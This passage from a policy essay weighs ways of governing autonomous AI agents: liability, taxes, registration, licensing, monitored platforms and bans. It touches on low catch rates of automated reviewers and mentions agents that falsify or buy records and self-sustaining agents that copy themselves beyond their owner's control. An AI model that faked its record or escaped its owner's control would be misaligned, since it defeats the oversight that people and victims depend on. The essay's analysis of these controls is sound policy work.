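Here L is the amount of work the firm's agents do, s is the share of that work the firm can verify, τ measures how well the agents' aims match those of people, and ℓ is what the firm has to pay for the harm from unchecked work. A firm that pays for little of the harm has little reason to check, as in the earlier example of the leaked customer details. As long as ℓ is above zero, a firm with more agents has more reason to check them.

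The model is theoretical, so it can't show how large ℓ is in practice or how firms respond to it. A tax on unsupervised actions would avoid the need to trace each harm to whoever caused it. But under a flat tax, a careful firm would pay as much per action as a careless one, so the tax might reduce the number of unsupervised actions without making any of them safer.

### Who is the agent, and who answers for it?

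Liability requires someone to hold liable, and Hadfield and Koh point out that legal identity had to be invented for people too. The Qin dynasty imposed surnames in the fourth century BCE to tax and conscript its subjects. US companies must register with a state before they can sue or be sued in its courts, which gives others the confidence to sign contracts with them. AI agents have no comparable system, and Hadfield and Koh set out several questions that anyone designing one would face.

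The simplest solution would be to register each agent to a person or company that answers for everything it does. But the law rarely holds people liable for what they could neither foresee nor control, and agents increasingly get instructions as vague as "go make $1 million". If owners are liable only for foreseeable harm, the victims of surprising behaviour may get nothing. Full liability would make owners bear risks they have no way to limit while using the agent, but they can at least decide not to use it.

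The law could make agents themselves liable by treating them as persons, as it treats companies, provided that they held assets a court could seize. This might give the victims of a self-sustaining agent someone to sue. It could also greatly worsen the problem of firms that can't pay damages, because an owner could divide her business among 100 agents with $1,000 each. The law would therefore also have to require agents to hold a minimum balance or carry insurance.

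*How long should an agent's record last?* A permanent record punishes bad behaviour, but it may also lead customers to choose a few agents with long, clean histories and give newcomers no chance. An agent might also falsify its record or buy another's. A record is informative only while the agent stays the same, and Andon Market's manager, for example, has run on at least two models under one name.

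Hadfield and Koh compare licensing agents to licensing professionals. Agents in law, finance or critical infrastructure might need special training or have to work on approved platforms that can monitor them. Such a platform would give general agents something trading programs already have, a single place where someone can check their actions and stop them. Its operator would also have power over every business that depended on it.

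Regulators can crash-test a car without visiting the factory, but Hadfield and Koh argue that to evaluate an advanced AI model, they also need to know about its training data and methods, which companies keep secret. Tax and drug inspectors have access to confidential records, but they use them to enforce existing rules. With AI, governments need the information to decide what the rules should be, and companies may present it selectively, as banks have done in stress tests.

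### Ban them, watch them or make firms pay?

Mitchell and other researchers argued in a 2025 paper that nobody should develop fully autonomous agents, because, in Anthropic's summary, risk grows with autonomy. The incidents of 2026 strengthen this case. Every substitute in the table depends on someone's foresight or on a remedy after the event. Someone has to set a limit at the right number, an automated reviewer has to recognise the danger, and liability needs a culprit who can pay. A ban protects people even from failures that nobody has imagined. It also applies to a firm's local rivals, so the firm loses no business to them by obeying. And it would take effect before anyone had released a self-sustaining agent that nobody could recall.

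The word "fully" makes the ban hard to define. The shop's agent works unwatched overnight, but the owner can stop it in the morning. If the ban covers that agent, it also covers coding agents whose work engineers check the next day. If one click on an approval prompt exempts an agent, firms will have someone click it. A ban only on agents that nobody can shut down would avoid both problems and cost firms little, because they have no competitive reason to release such agents. It would be hard to enforce against individuals with an open-weight model and a rented server, but it would give cloud companies a clear reason to refuse them service.

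Anthropic says people need to be "in a position to intervene when it matters." It opposes rules that require them to approve every action, because such rules cause friction without necessarily making anyone safer. The low catch rate in its later experiment supports this objection. Anthropic also reports that 80% of tool calls on its public API come from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions, so many developers already use safeguards other than approvals.

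Anthropic sells agents, and rules that slowed them down would hurt its business. The greater problem is that "in a position to intervene" is vague. Knight's staff were at their desks, saw the unwanted shares and had the power to disconnect the router. To make the standard meaningful, a regulator would have to ask how quickly an alert reaches someone, whether that person would understand it, and how much damage the agent could do before it stopped. A firm could test all three with a drill.

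Catalini and colleagues would rather make firms pay for the harm their agents cause and let them decide how to prevent it. The shop's owner knows better than a regulator that an agent could do harm with her customer list but not with inner tubes, and liability gives her a reason to act on that knowledge. They also want governments to fund tools for checking AI, since a firm that develops a better method captures only part of the benefit. But compensation comes only after the harm, which can't always be undone, and some firms can avoid paying it.

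The three positions differ on whether the shop's agent should be allowed to buy stock at two in the morning, while the owner is asleep. A supporter of liability would allow it as long as the owner can pay for the agent's mistakes. Anthropic's standard is unclear here, because the owner can't intervene, though an automated reviewer might do so for her. A supporter of a broad ban would stop the agent even if it had never made a mistake.

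Much of this disagreement is about which harms can be remedied later. An order for unwanted tyres can be, so liability and a spending limit are probably enough. An agent that can break into another company overnight needs controls that act faster than a person or a court. The case for a ban is strongest for agents that could go on copying themselves after their owner has lost control, because there may be no later remedy.

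### What would a firm do without being told?

A firm has good reason to adopt spending limits and automated review on its own, because they are cheap and prevent losses it would bear. Approving plans and auditing samples are also worth the money where mistakes are expensive. But a firm may overlook even a profitable control. Connecting Knight's limits to its router would surely have cost far less than $460 million. Knight had also had a warning in October 2011, when it lost nearly $7.5 million because one of its trading desks accidentally used test data in the real market. The SEC found that Knight fixed that fault but did not consider whether other systems could send mistaken orders.

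Other measures need a rule that binds competitors. The E-mini trades on only one exchange, so that exchange could pause it alone, and had software for doing so before the Flash Crash. Shares trade on many exchanges, and an exchange that paused a share alone would send its customers to the others without stopping the fall, so the exchanges needed a joint plan. Compulsory insurance, taxes and liability for harm to outsiders also need a binding rule, because they cost a firm more than they save it. A firm that took them on voluntarily would be at a disadvantage, like the shop that supervises alone in the two-firm game.

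Registration is somewhere in between. A wholesaler could refuse orders from agents without a registered owner. Hadfield and Koh note that merchants set up private systems for tracking reputations long before modern regulators existed. If enough wholesalers refused unregistered agents, honest shops would register without a law requiring it. Operators who expect to cause harm would stay unregistered and deal with one another, or with anyone who didn't check.

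Even a rule that binds everyone may not ensure that firms have the control that matters. The SEC's rule requires a broker's chief executive to certify every year that the broker's controls comply with it. Knight's chief executive signed the certificate in March 2012, five months before the loss. Because of a drafting error, it stated only that Knight had "processes" for complying, and the chief executive didn't notice. In the reviews behind the certificate, Knight had never considered what would happen if the router malfunctioned.
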